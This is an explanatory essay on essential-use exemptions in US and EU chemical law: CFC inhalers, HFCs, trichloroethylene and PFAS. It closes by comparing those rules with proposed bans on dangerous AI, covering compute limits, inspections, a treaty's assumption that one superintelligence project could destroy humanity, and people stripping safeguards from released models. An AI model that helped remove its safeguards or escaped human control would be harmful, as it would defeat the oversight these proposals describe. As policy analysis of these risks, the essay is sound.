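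The editors of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which published the study by Jena and colleagues, thought FDA should have waited for generic HFA inhalers, according to the inhaler trade publication OINDPnews (*JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA*, 2015). A physician writing in the same issue complained that the ban had replaced cheap generics with expensive brands of the same medicine.

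Waiting for generics would have meant keeping the exemption until at least February 2020, when FDA approved the first generic copy of an albuterol HFA inhaler. That was more than eleven years after the ban and later than the latest date in FDA's 2005 forecast. Until then, the United States would have needed about 1,200 tonnes of CFCs a year for albuterol, and the parties would have had to approve them every year. Decision XV/5 also required a specific end date, and "when the patents expire" would hardly have met that requirement. FDA by itself therefore could not have kept the exemption until generics arrived. The editors' criticism still has force against the choice of 2008, since FDA might have chosen a date two or three years later without breaking the treaty if the parties had agreed to approve the CFCs.

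FDA did not consider the supply of CFCs when it chose the withdrawal date. Honeywell told it that a plant in Louisiana could make CFCs for years, while other commenters said that this would violate American law and the Montreal Protocol. FDA answered that its conditions concerned the supply of substitutes, not of CFCs. It assumed in its cost estimates that CFC inhalers would otherwise have stayed available indefinitely. If the parties to the Protocol had soon stopped approving CFCs for inhalers, FDA's decision would have cost less than it estimated, because generic CFC inhalers would have disappeared anyway.

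### Epinephrine and the last asthma inhalers

Epinephrine, whose best-known brand was Primatene Mist, was the only inhaled asthma medicine sold without a prescription. It acts quickly but wears off sooner than albuterol and affects the heart more, and many doctors advised against relying on it. In 2005 the FDA noted that some patients might turn to Primatene if albuterol became too expensive.

No CFC-free epinephrine inhaler was on sale, so FDA could not use the four conditions and used the other route from the 2002 rule. In November 2008 it concluded that there was no substantial technical barrier to making an epinephrine inhaler without CFCs, and it ended the exemption on 31 December 2011. The conclusion was plausible, since firms had already reformulated albuterol and several steroids. But a company able to develop such an inhaler would still need time for trials and FDA's review before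 it could sell one.

Armstrong Pharmaceuticals, which made Primatene Mist, did not have a replacement ready. People who had used the inhaler without seeing a doctor now needed a prescription for another inhaler or had to take nonprescription tablets. In December 2012 a majority of the House of Representatives voted to let the company sell its remaining stock, but the bill failed because the procedure used required a two-thirds vote. In 2014 FDA's advisers voted against a version with HFA-134a because they doubted it was safe enough to sell without a prescription. FDA approved it in November 2018, almost seven years after the CFC version had left the market.

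The gap shows the drawback of the 2005 route. For albuterol, FDA had insisted on substitutes with a market record and enough manufacturing capacity for all patients. For epinephrine, it required only that a substitute be possible in principle. FDA could argue that patients had better medicines, including albuterol, and that a permanent exemption would have rewarded a firm for not reformulating. Neither argument helped people without a doctor, and albuterol had become more expensive in the meantime.

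FDA had meanwhile removed several drugs that firms no longer sold with CFCs. In December 2006 these included the migraine drug ergotamine. It dealt with the remaining asthma inhalers in FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010). This rule covered seven entries, and GAO (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, recorded effective dates spread over three and a half years:

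| Inhaled drug | Exemption ended |
|---|---|
| Nedocromil; metaproterenol | 14 June 2010 |
| Triamcinolone; cromolyn | 31 December 2010 |
| Flunisolide | 30 June 2011 |
| Pirbuterol; albuterol with ipratropium | 31 December 2013 |

FDA again relied on the absence of substantial technical barriers. The staggered dates gave patients time to change treatment and reflected how hard each product would be to replace. Before the last date, Boehringer Ingelheim had a propellant-free mist device as an alternative to its combined albuterol and ipratropium inhaler. Pirbuterol had no direct successor, so its users had to switch to another drug. The two-substitute rule had protected albuterol users from this, but not users of a less popular medicine whose maker chose to leave the market.

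### What FDA's list still exempts

The 2010 rule removed the last asthma and COPD inhalers from the list in 21 CFR 2.125(e) by the end of 2013. Anaesthetic sprays with a cannula, atropine inhalers and sterile talc stayed on the list. In 2016 FDA moved to delete atropine and talc because firms no longer sold approved versions with ozone-depleting chemicals. The anaesthetic spray therefore appears to be the only listed use left in 2026.

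That entry gives a firm no right to newly made CFCs, because the spray does not treat asthma or COPD and the parties no longer authorize new CFCs for American inhalers. The entry can matter only to a company with old stock or recycled gas, and only while FDA still allows the product. Most of the section is now reserved paragraph numbers and a procedure for adding uses, which few firms could have a reason to follow.

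### The same question for HFCs

The replacement propellants have since also needed special treatment. Drug companies call them hydrofluoroalkanes (HFAs), but environmental law calls them hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). They do not destroy ozone, but they trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so an albuterol inhaler containing 18 grams has about the same effect as 26 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The CFCs in older inhalers had several times that effect, so the switch helped the climate too, though the warming from a large number of inhalers still adds up.

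In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires EPA to cut US production and consumption of HFCs in steps to 15 percent of their baseline level by 2036. EPA enforces the limit by issuing a fixed number of allowances each year. For the first five years, the Act required EPA to give six applications all the allowances they needed before dividing the rest among other companies. Inhaler propellants were one of the six. The others included defence sprays, military uses and aircraft fire suppression, which resemble some of the uses EPA had exempted from its CFC bans.

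An inhaler maker applies to EPA each year and receives allowances that it can use only for inhalers. It usually passes them to the chemical company that produces or imports its propellant. A firm can ask for more if its sales are growing or a medical emergency raises demand. EPA has also banned most aerosols that use HFCs with a strong warming effect, but the ban exempts any use that receives these allowances that year. One decision therefore determines both whether inhalers get the gas and whether they may use it, whereas CFC inhalers needed separate decisions from FDA and the treaty parties.

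After the first five years, the AIM Act has its own test of essential use. EPA can renew the priority, for up to five years at a time, only if it finds that no safe or technically achievable substitute will be available for that use and that users cannot get enough HFCs from other sources, including reclaimed gas and earlier production. In 2025 EPA renewed the priority for inhalers for 2026 to 2030.

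This arrangement avoids the main fault of FDA's 1978 list, since the exemption ends unless EPA reviews it. It also gives companies more certainty than the yearly decisions under the Montreal Protocol did. Losing the exemption would also affect the gas supply less severely, because the law reduces HFC production without ending it. A firm without priority could still try to buy HFCs in the ordinary market, though at a higher price. Priority will matter more from 2029, when the national limit falls from 60 to 30 percent of the baseline.

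Companies are testing propellants that warm the climate much less. In 2025 Britain approved a version of AstraZeneca's COPD inhaler that uses HFO-1234ze, which has almost no long-term warming effect and is outside the AIM Act's limits. GSK has been developing an albuterol inhaler with HFC-152a, whose warming effect is less than a tenth of HFC-134a's. Before the priority ends in 2030, EPA will have to decide whether such products count as an available substitute for all inhalers, for particular drugs or only for the patients who can use them. The AIM Act's test for continuing the priority does not require two products or experience on the American market, and it includes no criterion for what patients would pay.

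## Essential-use tests in chemical law since 2016

The AIM Act's time-limited priority for inhalers had a precedent in TSCA. When EPA exempted mould-release sprays and aircraft cleaners in 1978, TSCA had no general provision for essential uses, so the agency wrote its own criteria. In June 2016, Congress rewrote section 6 of the act and added subsection 6(g), which sets out when EPA may exempt a use of a chemical from a ban.

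Congress also changed how EPA judges risk. In 1978 EPA weighed a chemical's benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The US Code now requires EPA to judge risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". EPA weighs benefits only later, when it chooses restrictions and considers exemptions. It can therefore find that a use poses an unreasonable risk to workers and still allow it for some years because the country needs the product.

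### The grounds for an exemption under TSCA

EPA can exempt a specific use if it finds any one of the following:

- the use is critical or essential, and no safer alternative is technically and economically feasible;
- complying with the restriction would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure;
- the use has a substantial benefit for health, the environment or public safety compared with the alternatives reasonably available.

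Under FDA's 1978 test, one adequate substitute was enough to refuse an exemption. Under section 6(g), a substitute rules out only the first ground for exemption. A firm could still qualify under the second if a quick changeover would cause a serious shortage, or under the third if its product protected health better than the substitute. The migraine inhaler that FDA exempted would have fitted the third ground well. However, the law permits but does not require EPA to grant exemptions, so a firm that meets one of the grounds has no right to an exemption.

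EPA must publish its analysis of the need for any exemption it proposes. It must also set a time limit that it considers reasonable for each exemption, and add conditions such as record-keeping or monitoring where they are necessary to protect health and the environment. It can later extend, change or end an exemption by issuing another rule with a public justification.

The exemptions matter most to users who need more than five years to change. EPA can give any user up to five years after a section 6 rule before a ban begins, without a finding of need, but a longer delay requires an exemption under section 6(g). Replacement parts for complex goods, such as cars, are easier to exempt. EPA must exempt parts designed before it publishes the rule, without proof that they are essential, unless they contribute significantly to the risk.

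TSCA had contained a stricter exemption since 1976, but only for polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), persistent chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment. Anyone could petition to keep making or selling PCBs, but EPA could grant an exemption only if it found that no unreasonable risk would result and that there had been good-faith efforts to develop a safer substitute. An exemption could last no more than a year. EPA could probably have put similar terms into its 1978 CFC rule but did not, and Congress also left the one-year maximum and the good-faith requirement out of section 6(g).

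### Trichloroethylene in battery factories

On 17 December 2024 EPA banned all uses of trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that causes cancer, most of them within a year. It also granted eight exemptions under section 6(g). Their terms are in part 751 of title 40, in the section that appears in eCFR's *Exemptions*, and all of them end on 18 December of the year shown:

| Exempted use of TCE | Ends |
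|---|---|
| Degreasing rocket engines for federal agencies | 2031 |
| Degreasing essential aerospace parts and narrow medical tubing | 2031 |
| Listed uses on military vessels | 2034 |
| Emergencies at NASA | 2034 |
| Making specialty microporous plastic sheet | 2039 |
| Making separators for lead-acid batteries | 2044 |
| Essential laboratory work | 2074 |
| Disposal of contaminated water from cleanup projects | 2074 |

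A separator is a porous sheet that keeps a battery's plates from touching while letting the acid through. Manufacturers mix a polymer with oil, form it into a sheet and dissolve out the oil to leave pores, and some use TCE as the solvent. The exemption covers only separators for lead-acid batteries, and only factories that were already using TCE to make them before 18 February 2025. Unlike the 1978 lists, which were open to newcomers, the TCE exemption prevents the use from spreading to new sites, but it also protects established producers from new competitors using the same process.

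The exemption also requires the factory to keep records and follow a workplace protection programme, which includes a limit on TCE in the air that workers breathe. Neither condition is in effect. The separator manufacturer Microporous and a battery industry group asked EPA and the courts in January 2025 to suspend them. *TCE Rule Takes Effect but Ultimate Fate Is Still Unknown* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that EPA accepted that the industry had raised serious concerns. Companies had argued that bringing exposure below 0.2 parts per million could disrupt critical uses.

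EPA postponed the conditions five times, for two or three months each time. It then postponed them until the end of the court case over the whole rule, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Unions and environmental groups are also parties to that case, which is before the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. In February 2026 the court dismissed the industry's requests for a stay as premature and refused EPA's request to put the case on hold.

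A separator factory can therefore use TCE without meeting the new exposure limit, although the regulation makes compliance a condition of the exemption. The older limit set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 100 parts per million, is 500 times higher. EPA delayed the new limit because enforcing one that factories could not meet would have turned the exemption into a ban. But the delay leaves workers without the protection that was supposed to make the exemption acceptable.

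EPA is also reconsidering other parts of the rule. In October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Additional Compliance Extensions for TCE Rule Amid Broader Reconsideration Effort*, it proposed extending the compliance deadlines for several chemical processes by about another year. It also proposed delaying the first cut in TCE use by makers of HFC-134a, the gas that replaced CFCs in albuterol inhalers. These uses have long phaseouts instead of exemptions, but the effect is similar as long as the deadlines keep being extended.

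### How much EPA must prove

The first major court test of the 2016 law concerned methylene chloride, a solvent in some hydrocarbon sprays of the 1970s. EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 uses of it and restricted 13 others. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* on 15 September 2026.

EPA had found that methylene chloride as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*, the court held that EPA had to assess each use separately. The court also held that EPA had not adequately justified a nearly complete ban or seriously examined the alternatives. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, adds that EPA must support its decisions under TSCA with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than general administrative law requires.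 EPA also cannot dismiss information in its record without a strong reason.

This ruling affects exemptions because a firm does not need one until EPA has justified a restriction on its particular use. For a solvent whose danger depends on ventilation and masks, the Fifth Circuit's reading would make it legally risky for EPA to ban a group of uses first and exempt some afterwards, as it did with aerosols in 1978. CFC sprays would probably have been an easier case, since their harm did not vary with the product. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* points out that the decision is binding only in the Fifth Circuit, so the court hearing the TCE case may disagree.

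### The European Commission's two criteria

In April 2024 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its own test. Under the European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024), a use of a "most harmful" substance is essential only if it meets both of these criteria:

- the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society;
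- there are no acceptable alternatives.

The Commission took the criteria from the Montreal Protocol's Decision IV/25 but added definitions because it thought the treaty's version was not general enough for all EU chemical laws. It defined the "most harmful" substances as those with certain hazards, such as causing cancer, disrupting hormones, being both toxic and persistent in the environment, or damaging the ozone layer.

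The first criterion applies to the chemical's function in a particular use, so a valuable product does not qualify automatically. A chemical that an aircraft engine needs for safety could pass, but one that only improves the look of the cabin carpet would not. A substance could qualify for hospital disinfection but not for ordinary household cleaning. The Commission would normally reject functions that provide only "convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury". FDA made a similar distinction in 1978 without writing it down.

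An acceptable alternative must be safer over its whole life cycle and work well enough for society's purposes. It can be a different product or process, and it can perform less well. Officials should consider the whole market, so one company's difficulty in switching would not be enough to make a use essential. FDA had refused to exempt silicone spray on similar reasoning.

The Commission was less clear about cost. Decision IV/25 counts only economically feasible alternatives, but the Commission left those words out of its general criterion. Laws that already include economic feasibility, such as REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, would continue to do so. The same expensive substitute could therefore rule out an exemption under one EU law but not under another.

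For uses that pass, the Commission recommends conditions to minimise exposure, plans for moving to substitutes and, usually, a time limit. None of this has legal force until legislators put it into a particular law, and the Commission acknowledged in 2024 that no EU law yet defined an essential use.

### Sorting the uses of PFAS

Much of the recent interest in essential uses comes from concern about per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals. Many of them repel water and grease, and they or their breakdown products persist in the environment for a very long time. Ian Cousins, a chemist at Stockholm University, and colleagues (2019) adapted the Montreal Protocol's test to them in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*. They sorted uses into three categories:

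| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential | Health, safety and society do not depend on the use | Ski wax, dental floss |
| Substitutable | The function matters, but adequate alternatives exist | Most firefighting foams, some water-resistant clothing |
| Essential | The function is necessary and no alternative is established | Some medical devices, protective clothing for workers |

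Under the categories Cousins and colleagues proposed, the slide fixative that FDA took off its proposed list in 1978 would have been "substitutable". Sorting by use suits a family as large as PFAS because regulators can ask what a chemical is for without first measuring the toxicity of every compound. Cousins and colleagues did not consider the essential category permanent and wanted continued pressure to find alternatives.

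By 2026 regulators had adopted the essential-use idea only in part. American states had gone furthest. Maine in 2021 and Minnesota in 2023 passed laws against products with intentionally added PFAS, and the broadest bans are now due in 2032. Both laws allow a "currently unavoidable use", which must be essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and lack reasonably available alternatives. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026, with an exception for some protective clothing. The French list resembles the sorting by Cousins and colleagues, but legislators chose the products themselves rather than setting up a general test.

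The EU has been slower. Its 2020 chemicals strategy aimed to phase out PFAS except where their use is essential, according to Ineris's *Progress on the definition of "essential use"* (2024). But when five European countries proposed a ban on nearly all PFAS in 2023, they based its temporary exceptions mainly on the availability of alternatives and the cost of a ban, without applying a formal test of essentiality. The ban had not become law by October 2026. Its definition of PFAS covers HFC-134a, so asthma inhalers might need another exemption.

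### Objections and replies

Critics ask who should decide what society needs, and food packaging shows why this is hard to answer. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, accepts that packaging helps to deliver food and reduce waste. But in *EU sets ground rules for essential use of hazardous chemicals*, it repeats its argument that packaging also serves marketing, convenience and global business models, so harmful chemicals in it are probably not essential by definition. A packaging manufacturer could answer that the Commission's list of necessary purposes includes storing and distributing safe food.

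The Commission replied that officials should judge what the chemical does in the package, not whether packaging is useful or a particular buyer wants it. This narrows the dispute considerably, but someone must still decide how much shelf life or grease resistance society can do without, and the Commission left it to each law to specify who decides. Legislators who name the exempt products, as in France, make the same judgment but need not give reasons for each exemption.

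The number of applications is a more practical problem. The PFAS proposal drew more than 5,600 comments in its 2023 public consultation, many from firms explaining why they needed an exception. The Commission suggests assessing broad groups of products where possible and stopping as soon as a use fails either criterion, so that officials need not study alternatives to a decorative coating, for example. But it also advises defining each use narrowly enough for an applicant to prove that no alternative exists. This conflicts with assessing broad groups, because narrow definitions improve decisions but increase their number. EPA faced the same problem with its 1993 aerosol ban.

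Exemptions also reward lobbying, because a firm that wins one can avoid the cost of changing while its competitors pay it. Time limits, published analyses and substitution plans make a weak case harder to hide, but they don't remove this incentive, since an expiry date gives a firm a reason to lobby again. In the TCE case, the separator manufacturers already had a 20-year exemption and still petitioned against its conditions. Their concern about the exposure limit may have been justified, but the case suggests that legislators should worry as much about the terms of an exemption as about who gets one.

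Another complaint is that the European test ignores risk. Keller and Heckman's *The European Commission Issues Guidelines on Essential Uses*, a law firm's analysis, stresses that the only question is whether a use is essential. A factory could therefore be barred from using a dangerous solvent even if it kept the solvent in a sealed system and nobody was ever exposed. The Commission does call for an assessment of exposure, but only to set conditions for uses that have already passed the test. The objection is strong where exposure is easy to control, but weaker for CFC sprays and for persistent chemicals, which can escape when people throw a product away.

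### Comparison with FDA's 1978 test

| | FDA, 1978 | TSCA section 6(g), 2016 | European Commission, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On the petitioner | EPA must make a finding and publish its analysis | Each law decides who must prove the use essential |
| Time limit | None | Required, with no maximum | Normally expected |
| Review | None scheduled | EPA can extend, change or end an exemption by rule | Recommended at a suitable time |

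In 1978 FDA could refuse a product simply for lack of evidence. Under section 6(g), EPA must first justify the restriction with evidence, then do the same for any exemption it grants, because opponents of either can go to court. In practice, much of the evidence on alternatives will still come from the firms that use the chemical. The Commission's guidance is closer to FDA's approach because it expects someone to show that alternatives are lacking.

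The required time limit fixes a fault in the 1978 list, but only if the period is reasonably short. The TCE exemption for laboratories lasts 50 years, longer than any CFC inhaler stayed on FDA's list. Section 6(g) does not require EPA to review an exemption before it expires, so if a good substitute for TCE in battery separators appeared in 2030, the exemption could still run until 2044 unless EPA issued a new rule to end it sooner. After 2044, the manufacturers would need a new rule to continue using TCE, whereas FDA had to complete a series of rulemakings to remove the CFC inhalers.

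## Defining prohibited AI development while permitting useful tools

The tests in chemical law start from a substance that a laboratory can identify. People who want to stop the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) but keep medical software and self-driving cars have no such starting point, so they must first define what they want to ban.

Some of them have cited the ozone rules, mainly in discussing whether governments can win and enforce a ban. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a post on a forum about AI risk, mentions the 1978 aerosol ban and concludes that companies oppose a ban while it threatens their profits and support it once they have a substitute that their rivals lack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Clean Air Act's ban on ozone-depleting substances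 as a precedent for restricting private firms to meet a treaty commitment. The summary of *Keep The Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, lists "environmentally destructive processes" among the things on which governments have already set limits. None of them makes the comparison that follows, with the wording of the 1978 rules.

### What each text prohibits

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Statement defines the ban by this capability but doesn't explain how to recognize it.

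Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full draft treaty to implement such a ban. They define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely wait for proof of that ability, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

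The limits apply to training, the process that sets a model's internal values, and count the arithmetic operations it uses:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with approval, monitoring and listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

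Owners would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, in declared facilities open to inspection. To prevent evasion, chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between them or work together on a job. FDA had to close a similar loophole in 1978, when it found that an atomizer with its gas and its medicine in separate containers might escape the ban.

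Aguirre wants governments to prohibit AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and to allow what he calls Tool AI. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties would be legal but need much more care.

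Tool AI must also stay under "meaningful human control". Aguirre takes this to mean that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous system comes with a guarantee limiting what it can do. The guarantee should state the probability of a failure and give a reason to believe that number. He admits that mathematical proofs of this kind work today only for quite short programs and simple properties. His definition is therefore clearer about systems at either extreme than about the most useful ones in between.

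Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban does not cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of an email. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'. EPA drew a similar line in 1978 when it exempted a CFC cleaner sold to factories but not the same cleaner sold to households.

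From 2 December 2026, Article 5 will also ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The European Commission had not proposed this ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament insisted on it after a scandal in late 2025 over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded agreement in a note on the negotiations that the ban should be "framed narrowly" to avoid catching harmless systems.

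The text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. A company may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it with the system, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the company has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

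People who use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

The rule on safeguards matters most for general image generators. The Next Web had described the provisional deal as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people or show them in sexual scenes. A general generator could have fallen outside that ban however many abusive images it produced, just as EPA had placed string confetti outside its 1978 ban because the CFC in it was "not exclusively" a propellant. The final text covers general generators too, but a company can still sell one if its safeguards are good enough.

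### Defaults, proof and expiry

The 1978 rules banned a substance doing a particular job in a particular kind of product. The AI texts divide up differently:

| Text | What it bans | Default and exceptions | Who must prove what | How exceptions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA and EPA, 1978 | A gas used as a propellant in a can | Banned, with listed essential uses | At FDA, the petitioner had to prove need | No date |
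| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | A capability | Banned, with no exceptions | Whoever wants the ban lifted must show consensus and public support | Not applicable |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Banned above a limit, with possible carve-outs | The developer must show that a run follows the rules | No date, but officials can change them |
| Tool AI, 2025 | Three properties combined | Tools allowed | The developer must support its safety guarantee | Not applicable |
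| EU emotion ban, 2025 | A function in two settings | Banned there, with medical and safety exceptions | Probably whoever relies on the exception | No date |
| EU intimate-imagery ban, 2026 | A function, and systems without safeguards against it | Other image-making allowed | The provider needs evidence that its safeguards work | No date |

None of the AI texts has an equivalent to FDA's essential-use test. The draft treaty lets its technical body approve "carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director considers safe. A carveout could permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or create a presumption that the body will approve a smaller one. A car company seeking a carveout would not have to show that it needed that much computation or that a smaller model would fail.

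If officials test only for safety, they don't have to decide what society needs, a question the European Commission still struggles with in its work on chemicals. But this also removes a useful restraint, because many medical and industrial applications could plausibly be called safe, and each approved run above the ceiling would give its developer experience with large-scale training. The technical body could fairly easily adopt FDA's question about alternatives by asking, before it approves an exceptional run, whether a model trained below the limit would do the job adequately.

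Aguirre does discuss need, though for a whole class of systems. He argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI without approaching human-level general intelligence, because narrow tools can already help doctors, chemists and physicists do better work. FDA reasoned similarly when it refused to exempt silicone spray. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He still thinks waiting is better, since nearly everyone could enjoy the benefits later if general AI became safe. That argument is weaker for people who are already seriously ill, and he offers no way for them or their doctors to apply for an exception.

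The European ban on intimate images relies on consent, whereas the 1978 rules relied on need. A clothing shop may offer a virtual fitting tool, and a hospital may simulate a patient's anatomy, if the tool exposes no intimate parts or the person has explicitly agreed. According to the regulation's introduction, doctors may also use such systems to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. For child sexual abuse material, consent is irrelevant, and the exception covers activities that national law permits, such as police investigations or tests of whether a system complies. These exceptions should cause fewer disputes than the FDA's, because a dated consent form is easier to check than a claim that no alternative exists.

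No exception in the AI texts has an expiry date. The EU regularly reviews Article 5 and could amend it, but an employer using the medical exception does not have to reapply. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could withdraw an exception, and its director could immediately tighten the training limits for 30 days in an emergency. However, the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto the body's decisions. Either could therefore keep an exception that was no longer needed, perhaps because its own companies depended on it. FDA's 1978 list was similarly hard to shorten. If each exception had an end date, either country could instead use its veto to block renewal.

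### Why a model is harder to classify than a gas

A chemist can identify CFC-12 from a sample, and its danger to ozone follows from its formula. No comparable test exists for an AI model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they say that nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Tests after training are more informative, but they come after the dangerous step and can reveal only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. Scher and colleagues also warn that someone may discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better, even though the model file is unchanged.

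Like a general AI model, a tank of CFC-12 had many possible uses, and no test of the gas could show which one it was for. But filling a can with the gas and a product fixed the gas's use. A can of furniture polish could not later become an asthma inhaler. A general AI model still has many uses after it is sold. The same model can write a letter, translate it and help plan a cyberattack, so a regulator cannot classify it by looking at what the seller supplied.

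Models can also change after sale. A buyer can train a model further or connect it to other software that lets it act on its own. That second change complicates Aguirre's definition, because a general and capable model without much autonomy may need only some added software to gain it. He recognizes that people generally remove the safety measures once a model's files are public, and he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release. The European ban on intimate images divides responsibility. The original company is responsible for misuse that needs no significant technical modification. Someone who alters the model to remove its safeguards and offers it to others for making such images also becomes responsible. This division is fair but will be hard to enforce against someone who posts the altered files online anonymously.

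Existing stock is also a larger problem for AI than it was for CFCs. The CFC cans that shops could still sell after the 1978 ban would soon be empty, but an AI model can be copied without limit and does not run out. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training, some of which anyone could download. They concluded that governments could not stop people from using the downloadable models. The draft therefore restricts only further training of those models, to prevent substantial improvements.

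The most important difference may be how much harm a single exception can do. Ozone loss depended on the total amount of CFC released, so an agency could exempt roughly 5 percent of aerosol use and still prevent most of the damage. Scher and colleagues believe that even one project that succeeds in building superintelligence could kill everyone. If they are right, a ban that stopped 95 percent of such projects would have failed. This is the main reason their draft includes inspections, a presumption of guilt and, as a last resort, military action, none of which would have made sense for a ban on aerosol propellants. For harms that add up case by case, such as intimate images, a ban with imperfect exceptions, like the CFC rule, fits much better.

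Substitutes were also easier to find in 1978, when cheaper propellants were already on sale. One commenter on *What does it take to ban a thing?* calls the CFC ban the most hopeful precedent for AI but doubts that AI has a replacement that would be as profitable for its makers. Another sees no clear line between safer, narrower AI and the riskier, more general kind, and expects companies to find reasons to build the riskier kind. Aguirre's best evidence against this is that some of the most capable systems, including those that recognize speech, generate images or make scientific predictions, are already narrow and need modest amounts of computation. These systems can replace general AI in those tasks, but they are a poor substitute for customers who want one system that can do any office job, the market the leading companies are pursuing.

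### Counting computation instead

The strongest reply to these difficulties is that governments can regulate training instead of classifying finished models. Training happens before a model exists, in a known place, on equipment that is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which a regulator can recognize by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

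EPA used a similar method in 1978, when it regulated the gas itself and relied on signed statements from buyers. The draft treaty would use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of the declared work to check that chips were not training large models. It also suggests that inspectors could require connections between chips that are too slow for training but fast enough to run a finished model, which needs much less traffic between chips. EPA had no equivalent option, because no manufacturer could have made a CFC-12 that worked in refrigerators but failed in spray cans.

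The limits leave room for small projects. A team running 16 H100 chips at realistic efficiency would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and a company could not easily reach the upper one with chips outside the monitored facilities. The upper limit is strict by recent standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much computation. The drafters say they chose a low figure to leave a margin for error, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study.

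A limit on computation is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the drafters fear. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The word "vehicle" may stand for danger to pedestrians, noise or dirty air, and the rule is badly specified if the word does not serve that purpose. The 1978 formula was a fairly good proxy because every gas it covered was long-lived and contained chlorine, although it missed carbon tetrachloride. The amount of computation is a weaker proxy because it measures how much work went into a model but indicates little about what the model learned.

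A limit on computation also gets weaker with time, unlike a limit on CFCs, because a CFC molecule does not destroy more ozone each year than it did before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with about 10²² operations, the lower limit in the draft, which 16 unmonitored chips can reach in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

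The draft deals with this by restricting research. It would prohibit or control work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and permit work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft calls research bans "normally a bad idea" but accepts this one as the only way to keep the limit meaningful. To decide what is permitted, however, officials would have to predict what a line of research might lead to, which counting computation was supposed to avoid. Such predictions are hard to make. The transformer's inventors presented it in 2017 as a better method for machine translation, which most people would have called a specific application.

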